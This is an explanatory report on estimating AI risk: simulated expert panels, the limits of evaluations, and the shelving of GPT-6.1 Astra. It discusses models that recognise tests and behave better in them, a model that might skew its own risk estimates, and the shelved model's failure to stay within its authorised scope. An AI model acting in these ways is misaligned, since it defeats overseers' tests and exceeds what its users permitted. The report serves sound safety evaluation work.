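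The workshop's participants favoured several risk models over a single best one. Two risk models may give different estimates of the expected loss but both show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be enough to choose the safeguard. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release is harder because it requires an upper limit on the risk, and any scenario the analysts left out makes their total risk estimate too low.

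### AI models as simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also used an AI model to simulate them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate profiles of experts with different cybersecurity backgrounds, had the estimating model answer the questions once with each of five profiles, and averaged the answers. This takes far less time than a human panel and is easy to repeat when a new benchmark appears.

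The estimated risk rose with task difficulty and changed in the expected direction when the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences was altered. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These are useful checks of consistency, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate.

The simulated answers also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This is weak support when the two groups disagree, because an estimate has a good chance of being near one or the other. In a separate comparison, the simulated experts gave a much lower estimate than the human experts of how much a model able to solve all of Cybench would help attackers. If the lower estimate is wrong, a developer who relied on it would underestimate the risk.

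The answers from all five profiles also come from one model, so they are not independent opinions, and averaging them will not remove the errors they share. Using models from several companies might help, though they were probably trained on much of the same text.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A capable model might detect how its answers will be used and skew them. Officials may also give less weight to a simulated panel than to a human one, even if the two forecast equally well.

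Organisers could test simulated experts with seed questions, as they would test people. A good seed question would be to forecast the results of the next laboratory trial, provided that the model answers before the results exist. The results of the 2025 trial are unsuitable for any model that may have read them in training.

### Why a model can look safer in a test than in use

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If a model exceeds its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers will see it exceed its instructions in only 1% of tests. Recognised tests also make a clean record misleading. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, but if the model recognised 240 of them, only the other 60 count and the bound is 5%. Developers can make tests harder to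 recognise by building them from real tasks, and can compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use.

Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance, which is called weak elicitation. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A trial with such users will underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. To find a model's limits, testers need suitable tools, many attempts and people who are good at using AI.

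Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Its developer may have trained it on the test questions, which raises the score without adding much ability. As the novice trial suggests, a model that answers correctly may also not be able to help someone do the task. Testers cannot assume that these errors cancel the ones that make a model look safer, because nobody knows how large each one is.

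Test results also go out of date. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Murray and colleagues based their method on benchmarks partly for this reason, although they consider trials with people more comprehensive. A developer could run automated tests on every model and a trial with people every year or so. It could use each trial to check how well the automated scores predict what people can do, and correct its estimates for models released between trials.

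### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because of the results of internal tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems its users had permitted.

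A test of whether a model acts without permission is closer to the harm than a set of puzzles is, because it measures the behaviour the company wants to prevent. A bad result is also easier to interpret than a good one, because it shows that the model can overstep. Good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test or that the testers tried too few situations.

OpenAI still had to judge how reliable the model needed to be. Suppose a model oversteps in five of 1,000 test tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.2%. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 2,000 times a day even at the low end. If the company considered that number unacceptable, measuring the rate more precisely would not change its decision.

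The company would also need to know how serious the violations were. Reading one extra file is much less serious than breaking into another organisation's computers, and counting them equally could lead to the wrong decision. Testers can describe what the model did in each case, but someone still has to judge which cases matter and how many to accept.

Postponing a release is mostly reversible, so OpenAI could act on a test result without knowing exactly how much harm the model would do. Showing that a later version is safe enough would take more evidence. To put the upper bound on the violation rate at one in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 independent tests with no violations, in conditions that the model could not distinguish from real use.
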